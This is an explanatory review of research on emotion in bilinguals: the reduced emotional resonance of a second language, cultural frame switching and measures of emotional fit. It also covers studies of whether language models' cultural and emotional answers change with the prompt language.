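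Del Maschio, Tirelli and colleagues (2025), in *Brain mechanisms of affective word processing in bilingual speakers*, scanned 36 Italian–English bilinguals during an emotional Stroop task. Emotional words in Italian, their first language, produced more activity than English ones in brain areas involved in attention, memory and emotion. The participants were proficient in English and used both languages fairly equally, so the first-language advantage isn't confined to beginners.

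### Rival explanations

One explanation is early learning. Pavlenko argues that small children connect words with sights, smells, touch, bodily feelings and memories, and that they learn the force of swearwords by being punished for using them. A language learned later in a classroom has far fewer of these connections. She also suggests that people may become less able to form them as they grow up, because our ancestors lived in small groups and had little use for an emotional bond with another group's language. She calls this evolutionary argument "purely speculative".

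Caldwell-Harris favours a second explanation, that a language gains emotional force from the situations in which a person uses it. According to *Emotionality Differences Between a Native and Foreign Language*, this happens because a phrase becomes associated in memory with whatever was going on when the person heard or said it. Childhood is important on this account because it is full of strong emotion, but a love affair or a frightening job at 30 could have the same effect.

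A third possibility is that people respond more strongly to a language they know better or use more often. A fourth is that a second language takes longer to understand, or requires so much attention that little is left for an emotional response.

The four accounts differ most clearly in their predictions for different kinds of bilinguals. The third column covers people who moved to an L2-speaking country as adults.

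| Explanation | Early bilinguals | Adult immigrants | Fluent late learners who never moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early learning | Strong responses in both languages | The L1 stays stronger even after decades | The L2 stays weaker despite their fluency |
| Emotional contexts | Each language is strong in the areas of life where they use it | The L2 gains force through friends, partners and children | The L2 is weak, except for subjects that have mattered to them in it |
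| Proficiency and frequency | The language they use most is stronger, even if it is the L2 | The L2 can catch up with the L1 or overtake it | Little difference if they use the L2 often |
| Slower or more effortful processing | No difference if both languages are equally easy | The gap shrinks as the L2 becomes easier | At most a slight delay |

### How the explanations stand up

Slowness alone can't explain the results. Davydova and colleagues gave people 15 seconds for each short passage, plenty of time for a delayed emotional response to appear. Slow reading should also affect neutral words, which the better studies use as a comparison. A more plausible explanation is that effort leaves less attention for emotion, particularly in the Polish film experiment, where the sentences were deliberately hard to judge. But effort should matter much less for single familiar words, and Jończyk and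 colleagues still found a difference with those.

Proficiency and frequency of use do have some effect. Degner and colleagues (2012) tested whether people respond faster to a positive word when it follows another positive word, which would suggest that they process the first word's emotional tone automatically. In the L2, only people who used the language often in daily life showed this effect. Sutton and colleagues (2007) found that negative words interfered more in English than in Spanish for 64 Spanish–English bilinguals who had learned English early and were now more comfortable in it. Del Maschio and colleagues suggest that proficiency matters more than other facts about a speaker.

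However, the Polish students in Jończyk and colleagues' study scored about 89 out of 100 on an English vocabulary test, in the advanced range. Segalowitz and colleagues (2008) tested 48 English–French bilinguals in Montreal who used both languages every day. They responded less automatically to the emotional tone of French words than to that of English words, and this difference was unrelated to how efficiently they recognised French words in general.

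The Greek–English study suggests that recognising a word as negative and reacting to it physically are separate processes, which would make these results easier to reconcile. Practice makes recognition faster and more automatic. It is much less clear whether practice also strengthens the physical reaction, because the studies that show an effect of frequent use mostly measured reaction times.

The two main explanations for the weaker bodily reaction are that people learned the second language later and that they learned it in less emotional contexts. Most research can't separate these, because people who learn a second language early usually also grow up among its speakers. Harris (2004), for example, found that 15 Spanish–English bilinguals who had learned English at about the age of four had similar skin responses in both languages. Another 21, who had come to the United States as teenagers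 or young adults, reacted more strongly to reprimands in Spanish. The first group had started learning English earlier, but they had also spent far more of their childhood using it.

In the same study, both groups responded most strongly to English taboo words. Pavlenko attributes this to a shift towards English dominance, but the second group was still dominant in Spanish. She also suggests that taboo words may be more acceptable in Spanish-speaking settings, which would explain the result in both groups. A strict early-learning theory would have predicted stronger responses to the Spanish words.

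Better evidence comes from people who learned a second language late but have had emotional experiences in it, such as Russian students at British universities, who worry about exams and essays in English. In *The emotional weight of university related vocabulary in Russian English bilinguals* (2021), emotionally loaded university vocabulary produced stronger skin responses than neutral words, to a similar degree in Russian and English. The students were late bilinguals, so early learning can't explain why the English words affected them. Words about subjects like plagiarism gained their emotional force from the students' experiences as adults.

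*Processing of Emotional Expressions in Hindi L1-English L2 Bilinguals* studied a similar division in India, where people mostly speak Hindi in private and English in academic life. English expressions produced strong skin responses in professional contexts but not in personal ones, as the emotional-contexts account predicts. But Hindi expressions produced strong responses in both. If context alone determined these responses, Hindi should have produced weaker ones in professional contexts, unless the participants also talk about work in Hindi. The simplest explanation is that early learning gives the L1 emotional force across a broad range of contexts, while the L2 gains it only in contexts where the speaker has needed the language.

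A study of Russian immigrants to the United States supports the same conclusion, though it relied on self-reports. Those who arrived after age 10 found both positive and negative emotion stronger in Russian. Those who arrived earlier found negative emotion stronger in Russian and positive emotion stronger in English. Strong negative emotion was associated with using a language in the family, and strong positive emotion with using it among friends. A theory based only on age would not predict that a person could find negative emotion stronger in one language and positive emotion stronger in the other.

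Pavlenko proposes a more decisive test, which would compare immigrants who raise their children in the L2 with immigrants who use it only at work. Nobody had carried it out by the time of her review. Raising children in the L2 is as close as an adult can come to experiencing childhood in that language. If emotional context matters, the first group should react more strongly to the L2. If the capacity to connect language with bodily emotion declines with age, both groups should react about as strongly.

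Learning a language early evidently doesn't guarantee that it lasts. Pallier and colleagues (2003) studied eight adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees could no longer pick out Korean sentences among other languages, and their brains responded to Korean no differently than to unfamiliar languages. The study did not test emotional words.

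The evidence therefore best supports emotional context as the explanation for why the L2 is weaker for some people and subjects than for others. Early learning probably matters too, because it would explain why Hindi keeps its force at work and why childhood reprimands have such a large effect. But there is little evidence that adults lose the ability to connect a new language with emotion.

### How general the effect is

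The effect is most reliable in people who learned their second language late, mainly in a classroom, and who still live among speakers of their first. It is clearest for taboo words and reprimands, which make up a tiny part of any language. Pavlenko doubts that such words can represent a whole language, and points out that bilinguals notice the difference mostly when speaking or remembering, activities that few experiments have examined.

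Memory studies are particularly inconsistent. People usually remember emotional words better than neutral ones, but Anooshian and Hertel (1994) found this advantage only in the L1. Ayçiçeği and Harris (2004) found that 42 late Turkish–English bilinguals remembered emotional words better in English, their L2. A later experiment with early bilinguals found no difference. The extra effort of reading an L2 word may make it more memorable, which would hide any loss of emotional force. Memory results are therefore weak evidence for or against the effect.

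Some physiological results also go against the general pattern. Caldwell-Harris and colleagues (2011) tested 64 Mandarin–English bilinguals, some of whom had spoken English from birth. The participants rated reprimands as more emotional in Mandarin, but their skin responses were similar in both languages. Endearments such as "I miss you" produced stronger responses in English among people equally good at both languages, and in Mandarin among those better at English. The researchers had asked participants to recall a situation where someone used each phrase, and suspected that this was harder in a less familiar language.

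Most of these experiments tested between 15 and 70 people, and English was usually the L2. Groups this small can easily miss a modest difference, so a finding of equal responses is weak evidence that there is none. They can also produce a difference by chance, which may be why the two fiction-reading studies disagree about fear and happiness. A Polish student who learned English at school will probably react less to an English insult than to a Polish one, but the research gives much less reason to expect a difference in a Pole who has argued with an English-speaking husband for 20 years.

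## Whether bilinguals' emotions change with the language they use

Using a second language might weaken a person's emotions or change which emotions they have. Research on cultural frame switching concerns the second possibility, although it began with pictures rather than languages. In 2000, Hong, Morris, Chiu and Benet-Martínez proposed that a bicultural person has two sets of cultural knowledge, and that a symbol of either culture can activate the matching set. They tested this on students in Hong Kong, which had been under British rule for more than 150 years.

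### The picture experiments

*Are Hong Kongese Still Bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025) describes the procedure, which Hong and other colleagues first reported in 1997. One group of students looked at eight symbols of Chinese culture, such as the Great Wall and a dragon. Another looked at eight American symbols, including Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, and a third looked at natural scenes such as clouds. All three groups then saw a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group. On a 12-point scale, they rated whether the others were chasing it (an external explanation) or it was leading them (an internal one). Earlier research had found that Chinese students tended to explain such scenes externally and American students internally.

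Students who had seen the American symbols averaged 7.22, towards the internal end of the scale, compared with 6.74 for those who had seen clouds and 6.28 for those who had seen the Chinese symbols. The method became popular because researchers could assign a cultural frame at random instead of comparing two countries that differ in many other ways. However, the 1997 study assigned sets of pictures to whole classes rather than to individual students, so differences between the classes may have contributed to the result.

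Such a cue can only activate knowledge a person already has, so the theory applies to biculturals and not to every bilingual.

A language could plausibly have the same effect as the pictures. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* mentions a survey in which managers in Hong Kong rated conformity and tradition as less important, and achievement and hedonism as more important, when they answered in English rather than Chinese. Pictures can also affect how people speak. *Effect of culture relatedness on affective neural responses to words* describes a study in which Mandarin–English bilinguals in the United States spoke English more slowly and less fluently after seeing Chinese icons than after seeing American ones, even when telling stories unrelated to either culture.

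### Whether the picture experiments replicate

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales repeated the Hong Kong research in six preregistered experiments with 2,671 participants in total. None reproduced the effect. In the first, 369 students gave average ratings of 8.83 after American pictures, 8.73 after clouds and 8.66 after Chinese pictures. The order was the same as in 1997, but the gap between the American and Chinese groups was only 0.17, compared with 0.94 in the original, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment had about a 76% probability of detecting an effect as large as the original.

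All three averages were well above those of 1997. The researchers had redrawn the fish because the published picture was blurry, and the new picture may have looked more like a leader with followers. They also gave the students English materials, which might have pushed everyone towards a Western frame. Later experiments dealt with several such problems. One recruited a wider range of adults, including people who had grown up in Hong Kong in the 1990s. Another used only English and a third only Chinese, and neither found the effect.

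*New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. Students in both Hong Kong and mainland China gave more external explanations after seeing Chinese pictures than after seeing American ones. Adults born before 1978, when China began to open to foreign companies, showed no such difference. The older group is a useful control because some pictures might affect anyone, whatever their culture. In one earlier study, looking at crowded Japanese street scenes temporarily changed how people processed information. But Wang and colleagues changed the questions instead of attempting an exact replication, and their Hong Kong sample had only about 120 people.

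Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales suggest that Hong Kong may have changed since its return to China in 1997, so that its people no longer switch frames as they once did. That is hard to reconcile with the positive result from Hong Kong students in the same period. The original effect may instead have been much smaller than it seemed. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues reviewed 70 close replications of social priming studies in general. Of these, 94% had smaller effects than the originals, and only 17% had a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

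The six large experiments deserve more weight than the small one, so pictures are probably a weak and unreliable cue. Language could still have an effect, because it is present throughout a conversation or questionnaire, while the pictures appear only briefly beforehand.

### Two early studies of emotion

Perunovic, Heller and Rafaeli (2007), in *Within-person changes in the structure of emotion*, asked East Asian Canadians to keep diaries of their emotions and examined how positive and negative feelings were related, rather than how strong either was. Among Westerners, the two are usually inversely related: the happier people feel, the less sad or irritated they are. East Asians more often report both together. The Canadians' positive and negative feelings were inversely related when they had recently spoken a non-Asian language or identified with a Western culture, but this relation disappeared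 when they had recently spoken an Asian language or identified with an Asian culture.

This fits frame switching well, and reduced emotional resonance doesn't obviously predict it. But the study didn't randomly assign the language participants spoke. Someone who speaks Cantonese with her parents and English with her colleagues changes company, place and topic along with the language. A family dinner may produce more mixed feelings than a day at the office, even in a family that speaks only English. The study also didn't compare the participants with people in Asia, so its inference that they had become more like East Asians relies on other research about East Asians.

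Alexia Panayiotou gave Greek–English bilinguals the same story in both languages. According to *Cultural Experience Influences Multisensory Emotion Perception in Bilinguals*, they felt concerned for the main character when they heard it in Greek and indifferent when they heard it in English. They may have judged the character by the cultural expectations associated with each language. However, reduced emotional resonance in a second language would also produce indifference to the English story in anyone whose first language is Greek. A story that aroused more concern in English than in Greek would be better evidence of frame switching.

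### How researchers measure emotional fit

Measuring emotional fit avoids some of these problems because it compares bilinguals directly with people from each culture. De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita (2020) explain the usual method in *My Emotions Belong Here and There*. Participants describe a recent situation that matches a prompt, such as an occasion at work when they felt proud or superior, and rate how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions, from 1 to 7. To measure someone's fit with Korean culture, the researchers average the ratings that people in Korea gave for the same type of situation, then correlate the person's ratings with that average. If the person is in the Korean group, the researchers leave that person's ratings out of the average so that they aren't compared partly with themselves.

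A correlation depends on the pattern of the ratings, not their overall level. For example, if Koreans in some situation averaged 6 for shame, 4 for anger and 2 for pride, someone who answered 5, 3 and 1 would correlate perfectly with them despite feeling every emotion less strongly. Someone who answered 2, 4 and 6 would have the opposite pattern. A second language that weakened every emotion equally would therefore leave fit unchanged, so the measure helps separate frame switching from reduced emotional resonance.

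Before averaging people's fit scores, the researchers convert each correlation *r* with Fisher's formula, *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. This stretches the upper end of the scale, so a score can exceed 1. Koreans in Korea averaged 1.05 for fit with the Korean pattern, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.78. European Americans averaged 0.63, equivalent to about 0.56. People with no Korean background therefore match the Korean pattern fairly well, presumably because an insult or a success leads to similar emotions in many places. The gap was smaller for the Turkish pattern, where Turks averaged 0.80 and Belgians 0.62. Because the cultures differ so little, any effect of switching is likely to be small and hard to detect.

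The method also excludes words whose emotional meaning differs between groups. Turkish Belgians associated "resigned" with both good and bad feelings, and some explained that they took it to mean accepting *kismet*, or fate. De Leersnyder and colleagues removed such words, leaving 17 of the 20, so that all groups rated the same emotions. *Cultural fit in emotion versus language*, a study of Belgians and Turkish migrants, points out that this can underestimate real differences between cultures. If a bilingual's idea of resignation changed between Turkish and Dutch, the fit score would not reflect this clear example of a language-indexed repertoire.

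### Telling a crossover from a loss of fit

In this invented example, a bilingual called Mei completes the survey once in Chinese and once in English. The first column of numbers shows her fit when she answers in Chinese, and the other two show different results she might get in English.

| | In Chinese | In English: crossover pattern | In English: loss of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the Chinese average | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
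| Fit with the British average | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Her fit with the Chinese average falls by 0.15 in either case, so researchers who compared her only with Chinese people could easily mistake a loss of fit for frame switching. They also need her fit with the British average. In Chinese, she fits the Chinese average better than the British one by 0.15. With a crossover, she fits the British average better by 0.15 in English, so the difference between the two scores changes by 0.30. With a loss of fit, she still fits the Chinese average better by 0.15 in English, so the difference doesn't change.

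The shift can also be one-sided. If Mei's Chinese fit fell to 0.45 in English while her British fit stayed at 0.45, the difference between the two fits would change by 0.15, but she would be no closer to the British. The same test works for a language model, with the prompt language in place of the survey language.

A loss of fit is easier to produce than a crossover, in which fit with one culture rises while fit with the other falls. *Cultural fit in emotion versus language* found that people who fit one culture better also tend to fit the other better. Careless answers or an unusual situation are likely to lower both scores.

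### The experiment with Chinese–English bilinguals

Zhou and colleagues came closest to this test. They randomly assigned 178 Chinese–English bilinguals to answer in Chinese or English, so the choice of language couldn't depend on who they were with or the topic, as it could in the diary study. The bilinguals were all born in China and had spent most of their lives there. The researchers compared them with British people who spoke only English and Chinese people who spoke only Chinese. Each of these comparison groups fit its own culture best, which shows that the measure could distinguish the two cultures.

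The bilinguals fit both cultures about equally well, and Zhou and colleagues found no evidence of "true frame switching". Instead, they found the drop in fit among people with little exposure to English. The drop was in the same direction when they defined low exposure as less than a year in an English-speaking country, a group that included 45% of the bilinguals.

The researchers suggest that good-quality contact with Westerners reduced this loss by helping people adjust their English emotion concepts. For example, someone who has often heard English speakers describe themselves as frustrated would learn what usually causes the feeling and what tends to go with it. A simpler possibility is that people with less experience of English were unsure what some of the words meant. Their ratings would then be more erratic, and erratic ratings match any average less well. Contact would help with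 this too, so the finding about contact fits both explanations.

Participants who answered in English rated the same English words as the British group, and those who answered in Chinese rated the same Chinese words as the Chinese group. This shared wording could have raised participants' fit with the culture whose language they were using, even without frame switching. The absence of a crossover is therefore stronger evidence against frame switching than it may seem.

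The experiment is a weaker test of biculturals, because many of the participants may not have been bicultural. Each person also answered in only one language, so the averages could mask a few people who did switch.

People could fit two cultures equally well by alternating between two patterns or by having a single blend of both. Changing the language produced no alternation, so a blend is the more natural interpretation here. Wang and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martin and Shao that found something similar outside emotion. People who had grown up with two cultures explained behaviour in the same way after Chinese and Australian cues, while those who had met their second culture later changed their explanations. Martin and Shao suggested that early mixing creates one hybrid way of thinking, which in Weinreich's terms resembles a compound arrangement more than a coordinate one. But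 the original Hong Kong students had also grown up with both cultures and seemed to switch, so Martin and Shao's account may not apply to everyone.

### Language, setting, company or identification

Even where people's responses differ between languages, their upbringing may matter too. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, asked people to group objects. Bilingual Chinese participants were more likely than European Americans to group things by their relationship, such as a monkey with a banana, and less likely to group them by category. This was true whether the Chinese participants were tested in English or Chinese. Language also had an effect, since those from mainland China and Taiwan made more of these relational groupings in Chinese than in English.

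De Leersnyder and colleagues tested whether *setting* affects emotion. They expected immigrants' emotions to fit their heritage culture better at home and the majority culture better at work or school. Forty-nine Korean Americans described one situation from each setting. At home, their average fit was 0.76 with the Korean pattern and 0.66 with the European American one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). At work or school, there was practically no difference.

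In a second study, 144 Turkish Belgians each described situations from only one setting. This prevented them from exaggerating the contrast between home and work, but the study therefore compared different people rather than the same people in both places. Those who had immigrated fit the Turkish pattern slightly better than the Belgian one at home (0.67 against 0.61, p = 0.070) and neither better at work. Those born in Belgium fit the Belgian pattern better at work or school (0.68 against 0.60, p = 0.013) and neither better at home.

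The paper presents these results as evidence of frame switching. But when the researchers tested whether the setting changed which culture people fit better, they found no reliable effect overall and no reliable difference in the effect between generations (p = 0.508). At most, each generation fit one culture better in one setting, without fitting the other culture better in the other setting. The difference between the generations was much clearer, with the immigrants fitting the Turkish pattern better overall and the second generation fitting the Belgian one better (p = 0.002). Where people grew up was therefore more reliably associated with their emotions than where the emotion occurred.

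People's friendships were more consistently associated with fit. Korean Americans with more Korean friends seemed to fit the Korean pattern better in unpleasant situations, but not in pleasant ones. Turkish Belgians who spoke more Turkish with their friends fit the Turkish pattern better. Neither the ethnicity of colleagues and neighbours nor the number of years spent in Korea or Turkey predicted fit. De Leersnyder and colleagues suggest that people discuss upsetting events mainly with close friends, who reinforce or question their reactions. It is also possible that people become friends with those who already react as they do.

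In the Turkish results, the effect of speaking Turkish is hard to separate from the effect of having Turkish friends. The researchers asked which language people spoke with friends mainly as an indirect way to find out whether those friends were Turkish. A direct question about having many Turkish friends also predicted fit when analysed alone. When the researchers analysed both questions together, along with people's attitudes to contact with Turks, only the language question still predicted fit. Speaking Turkish may matter in itself, but the language people speak with their friends may also be a better indicator of who those friends are than a general statement about having many Turkish friends.

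The results for *cultural identification* seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different things. In the diary study, identifying with an Asian or Western culture was associated with that culture's emotional pattern. Among Korean Americans and Turkish Belgians, the wish to maintain heritage values and traditions was unrelated to fit. Identification may matter when a person is thinking about a culture, even if their general loyalty to it doesn't. For example, a woman may want her children to keep Turkish customs but not have Turkey in mind while she argues with a Belgian colleague.

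Language can also change what people are willing to say about their feelings. *Inside the kaleidoscope* describes Mandarin–English bilinguals in the United States who rated emotional phrases as stronger in Mandarin but preferred to say "I love you" in English, because they saw fewer social constraints on saying it. It argues that speaking a language activates different values and expectations, so differences between languages don't come only from ability or age of learning. The studies of emotional fit rely only on people's own reports, and someone influenced by such norms might report more pride in an English survey without feeling more of it. But some Mandarin–English bilinguals had stronger skin responses to English endearments, which suggests that the difference may not always be limited to expression.

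The evidence that language alone switches a bilingual's emotions is weak. The diary study is the most favourable to frame switching, but it observed people in daily life, where a change of language usually comes with other changes. A Turkish Belgian who speaks Dutch at work and then phones her sister in Turkish is talking to a different person, with whom she shares a past, and probably about a different subject. Any of these differences could affect how she feels. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the language, no crossover appeared.

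## Whether a model's answers change with the language of the prompt

Researchers can change only the language more easily with a model than with a person. A model can answer the same question in Chinese and in English without a change of company, place or mood, and without remembering its first answer. But as in research on people, a translated question is never quite the same question, and a higher score in one language may only mean that the model gives higher scores in that language whatever the question.

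### The Chinese and English questionnaires

Lu and colleagues gave GPT and ERNIE seven tasks from cultural psychology in both languages. According to Sun and Wang, who later tried to repeat the study, the models were a preview version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and ERNIE 3.5.

Four tasks measured *social orientation*, which is how far someone puts the group before the self. Three were rating scales, with 21 statements in total. In the fourth, the respondent shows how close they feel to someone else by choosing from pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees. The other three tasks measured *cognitive style*. They tested whether someone explains behaviour by personality or circumstances, judges an argument by formal logic or intuition, and expects a situation to last or to change.

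The researchers collected 100 answers in each language for each measure. MIT Sloan reports that the shift towards relationships and context in Chinese held in both models, across different measures and prompt formats. The variety of tasks strengthens this finding. A model that agreed with more statements in Chinese would score higher on the collectivism scales, but that wouldn't affect which circles it chose or explain why GPT, when prompted in Chinese, was more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your peace of mind".

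Sun and Wang report that Lu and colleagues set the models' *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to 0. At that setting a model nearly always chooses the most probable token, so a hundred answers to one question are closer to a single answer repeated than to the answers of 100 people. A statistical test that treats them as independent can make a small difference look certain. Varying the questions is more informative, but each task had only 4 to 12 of them. The models may also have been trained on the questions from every task except the attribution task, about the causes of behaviour, which was the only one to use unpublished items.

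When Lu and colleagues also told the models to take the role of a Chinese person, the answers in English became more like those in Chinese. This suggests that a model does not need Chinese words to produce the Chinese pattern.

### A test with eight models

Sun and Wang could not repeat the study exactly, because Lu and colleagues had not released their items or prompts. They wrote new ones, with 30 to 60 items in each of four experiments, and required the models to justify their answers. They tested eight models released in late 2024 or 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B.

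None of the four experiments showed an overall effect of language. In the first, the average difference between Chinese and English was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is an effect size of *d* = 0.045, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

However, that experiment was a poor substitute for the three collectivism questionnaires, though Sun and Wang present it as a better version of them. In their sample item, two people have quarrelled, and the model estimates how likely their relationship is to improve. This measures optimism about change, not whether the group comes before the self. A model could be strongly collectivist in Chinese and individualist in English and still give the same answer in both languages.

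In their second experiment, on the causes of behaviour, Sun and Wang told models in both languages to respond as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers resemble Chinese ones, which would suggest little difference between the languages here. Sun and Wang also ran their experiments without a role or cultural framing and report no significant difference between the two versions. This makes the flaw less serious, but the results they present come from the version with the role.

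Their sample prompt also tells the model not to assume anything about cultural background, and to give a neutral rating of 4 if the scenario lacks detail, which would tend to hide cultural differences. A bicultural person given the same instructions might also answer similarly in both languages.

The models also differed in ways that the averages hide. On the causes of behaviour, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.54), while those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 were each about 0.18 points lower. Across the four experiments, 7 of the 32 comparisons between languages were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Language therefore affected some models, but Qwen's ratings shifted in the opposite direction to those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE, so at most one direction can match the cultural difference between Chinese and American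 people.

Only one task, an extra one with the overlapping circles, used an original item. On that task, ERNIE's answers differed between the languages, as Lu and colleagues had found, but GPT's did not. Sun and Wang's experiments are good evidence that the original finding doesn't extend to models in general, but weak evidence that it was wrong about GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, since both the models and the questions had changed.

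### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Hu and colleagues tested both GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 in Chinese and in English, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the model from that of the language. They collected 100 answers for each combination, at a temperature of 1 so that the answers could vary. Separate image models, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, did the drawing tasks. Each task used only one prompt per language, so the results could depend on the prompt's wording.

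The crossover pattern appeared in one task, in which the models read about an employee who kept arriving late and rated ten possible causes from 1 to 7. They rated individual causes lower in Chinese than in English (4.68 against 4.74) and group causes higher (3.05 against 2.93). But the differences are very small, and only ERNIE rated individual causes lower in Chinese.

In another task, the models chose which two of three things belong together, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog. A higher score means more pairs based on a relationship (seagull and sky) and fewer based on a category (seagull and dog). GPT-4o scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, so it resembled the bilinguals from mainland China and Taiwan, who also made more relational groupings in Chinese. ERNIE showed the opposite pattern, scoring 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Because these differences nearly cancel out,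 the average for the two models was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04).

This result is hard to explain on the switching view. If Chinese text teaches a model to group things by relationship, the effect should be at least as clear in ERNIE, whose developers trained it on a very large amount of Chinese text. But GPT-4o's answers looked like cultural frame switching and ERNIE's looked like the opposite, so a researcher who tested only one of the models would have missed the conflict.

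### Excitement and calm

Unlike the two earlier studies, Hu and colleagues' study included four tasks about emotion. The most direct one asked the model to rate how often it would ideally want to have each of 39 feelings, with 5 as the top rating. These included excited states (high-arousal positive affect), which Americans tend to favour, and calm ones (low-arousal positive affect), which Chinese people tend to favour.

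| Model and prompt language | Excited states | Calm states | Excited minus calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, Chinese | 4.12 | 4.72 | −0.60 |
| Both models, English | 4.52 | 4.93 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 3.89 | 4.61 | −0.72 |
| GPT-4o, English | 4.11 | 4.87 | −0.76 |
| ERNIE 4.5, Chinese | 4.36 | 4.83 | −0.47 |
| ERNIE 4.5, English | 4.93 | 5.00 | −0.07 |

English raised both ratings, so there was no crossover. The excitement ratings alone would have shown the expected cultural difference. That difference was 0.40 points, and its effect size was large (*d* = 0.93) partly because a model's answers vary little from one run to the next.

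The last column might show a weaker kind of switching, but only in ERNIE. On average, the models' preference for calm over excitement was 0.19 points smaller in English, as one would expect if English made excitement relatively more attractive. But GPT-4o's preference was practically the same in both languages, and if anything slightly stronger in English.

ERNIE's ratings are hard to interpret because they were at or near the top of the scale. In English, it gave calm states the maximum rating in all 100 runs. Its Chinese rating for calm was already 4.83, so it could rise by only 0.17, while its rating for excitement could rise by 0.64. If English pushed every rating towards the maximum, the gap between excitement and calm would shrink without any change in what the model preferred. This *ceiling effect* would also hide a real difference between two cultures, since two ratings at the maximum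 can't differ.

Hu and colleagues attribute the inflated ratings to the models' "service persona". This is plausible, because people asked to rate an assistant's answers may well reward a positive tone. But they tested the models only after post-training, so they can't show that the models had different emotional patterns in Chinese and English before it. The wording of the question may also have inflated the ratings, because in an ideal world someone could be both often excited and often calm, so high ratings for both are consistent.

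Forced choices avoid this problem, because a model that chooses one option must reject the other. In another task, the models had to choose which face they would rather be from pairs that differed in how broadly they smiled. They chose the bigger smile 73% of the time in English and 65% in Chinese, the difference Hu and colleagues expected from research on people. Taken alone, this result is the best evidence for the switching view in any of their emotion tasks.

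The models' other answers about the faces suggest that they may simply have read the pictures or followed the instructions less reliably in Chinese. They also chose the bigger smile more often in English than in Chinese when asked which face was more excited (87% against 82%) and which was happier (93% against 86%). When asked which face was calmer, they chose the bigger smile 22% of the time in English and 25% in Chinese, which is not a reliable difference. On all four questions, the Chinese answers were closer to the 50% that random guessing would produce.

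The models also described their ideal state in their own words. The English descriptions averaged more excited words than the Chinese ones (1.50 against 0.44) and more calm words (2.83 against 1.90). Longer answers tend to contain more emotion words, so the proportions are more useful. Excited words made up about 35% of the two kinds combined in English and 19% in Chinese. This fits the cultural difference, but it again comes largely from ERNIE, since GPT-4o averaged only 0.06 excited words per answer across the two languages.

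Finally, Hu and colleagues asked the image models to draw a situation in which they had succeeded at something important. Requests in Chinese produced more excited pictures than requests in English (105 against 87) and fewer calm ones (12 against 31). This is the opposite of the expected pattern, but it may come from the scoring. Two other models judged the pictures, following Chinese instructions for the Chinese condition and English instructions for the English one. If those judges apply "high arousal" more freely in Chinese, that could explain the difference. The choice of image model had a clearer effect than the language. DALL-E 3, from the United States, produced 2 calm pictures of success, and the Chinese model iRAG-1.0 produced 41.

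GPT-4o's ratings look closest to the single-repertoire view's prediction, with the same preferences in both languages, expressed slightly more strongly in English. But the results as a whole fit the no-counterpart view better, because English prompts made the models seem more American in one task and less American in another. Only two text models were tested, with one prompt per task, so there could still be a small or inconsistent form of switching.

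### Changing the language or naming the culture

If a model has learned Japanese norms, a user could try to bring them out by writing to it in Japanese or by telling it in English to answer as a Japanese person. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) compared these two methods in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They asked ten models 24 questions from the Hofstede Values Survey Module and 39 from the World Values Survey, two questionnaires with published results from many countries. They used 11 languages and paired each language with a country or region, such as Turkish with Turkey and Arabic with Egypt or the Arab countries.

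Each prompt had four versions. Three were in the local language, of which one specified no perspective, one asked for a human's perspective and one asked for the perspective of a person from that country. The fourth asked for the same national perspective in English. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. With 12 repetitions at different settings, the tests produced 332,640 answers.

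Using a country's language and naming the country both changed the answers, and both could move them somewhat towards those of people in that country. Naming the country worked better, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. Whatever the method, the answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance.

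If anything, the comparison favoured the local languages. The World Values Survey items used the survey's official translations, so a model prompted in German answered nearly the same question as the Germans in the survey. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that where the English version asks about "having casual sex", the German one asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. A model might disapprove more in German because the question sounds worse. As in the emotion survey of Chinese–English bilinguals, shared wording could bring the model's answers closer to those of local respondents without any frame switching.

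These results concern values. The questionnaires were less suited to feelings, since models often gave no direct answer when asked how often they felt nervous or tense. Still, the results weaken one part of the switching view. If the language itself activates Japanese norms, a prompt that mentions Japan should elicit them better in Japanese than in English, but it did not. The models could apparently draw on what they knew about Japanese values equally well in English, as the findings of *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* suggest they would. A bicultural person may also respond to the name of a culture, but psychologists became interested in language because they thought it could activate a culture without anyone naming it.

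Earlier research on values is similarly mixed. In a 2024 study by Kharchenko and colleagues, which Bulté and Rigouts Terryn review, five models gave advice on dilemmas about five cultural values. Changing the language brought the advice significantly closer to human differences only for GPT-4o, only on individualism versus collectivism, and only in languages with plenty of training text. Lu and colleagues measured something close to this in an earlier GPT model, in two such languages, so their finding may be real but unusually favourable to the switching view.

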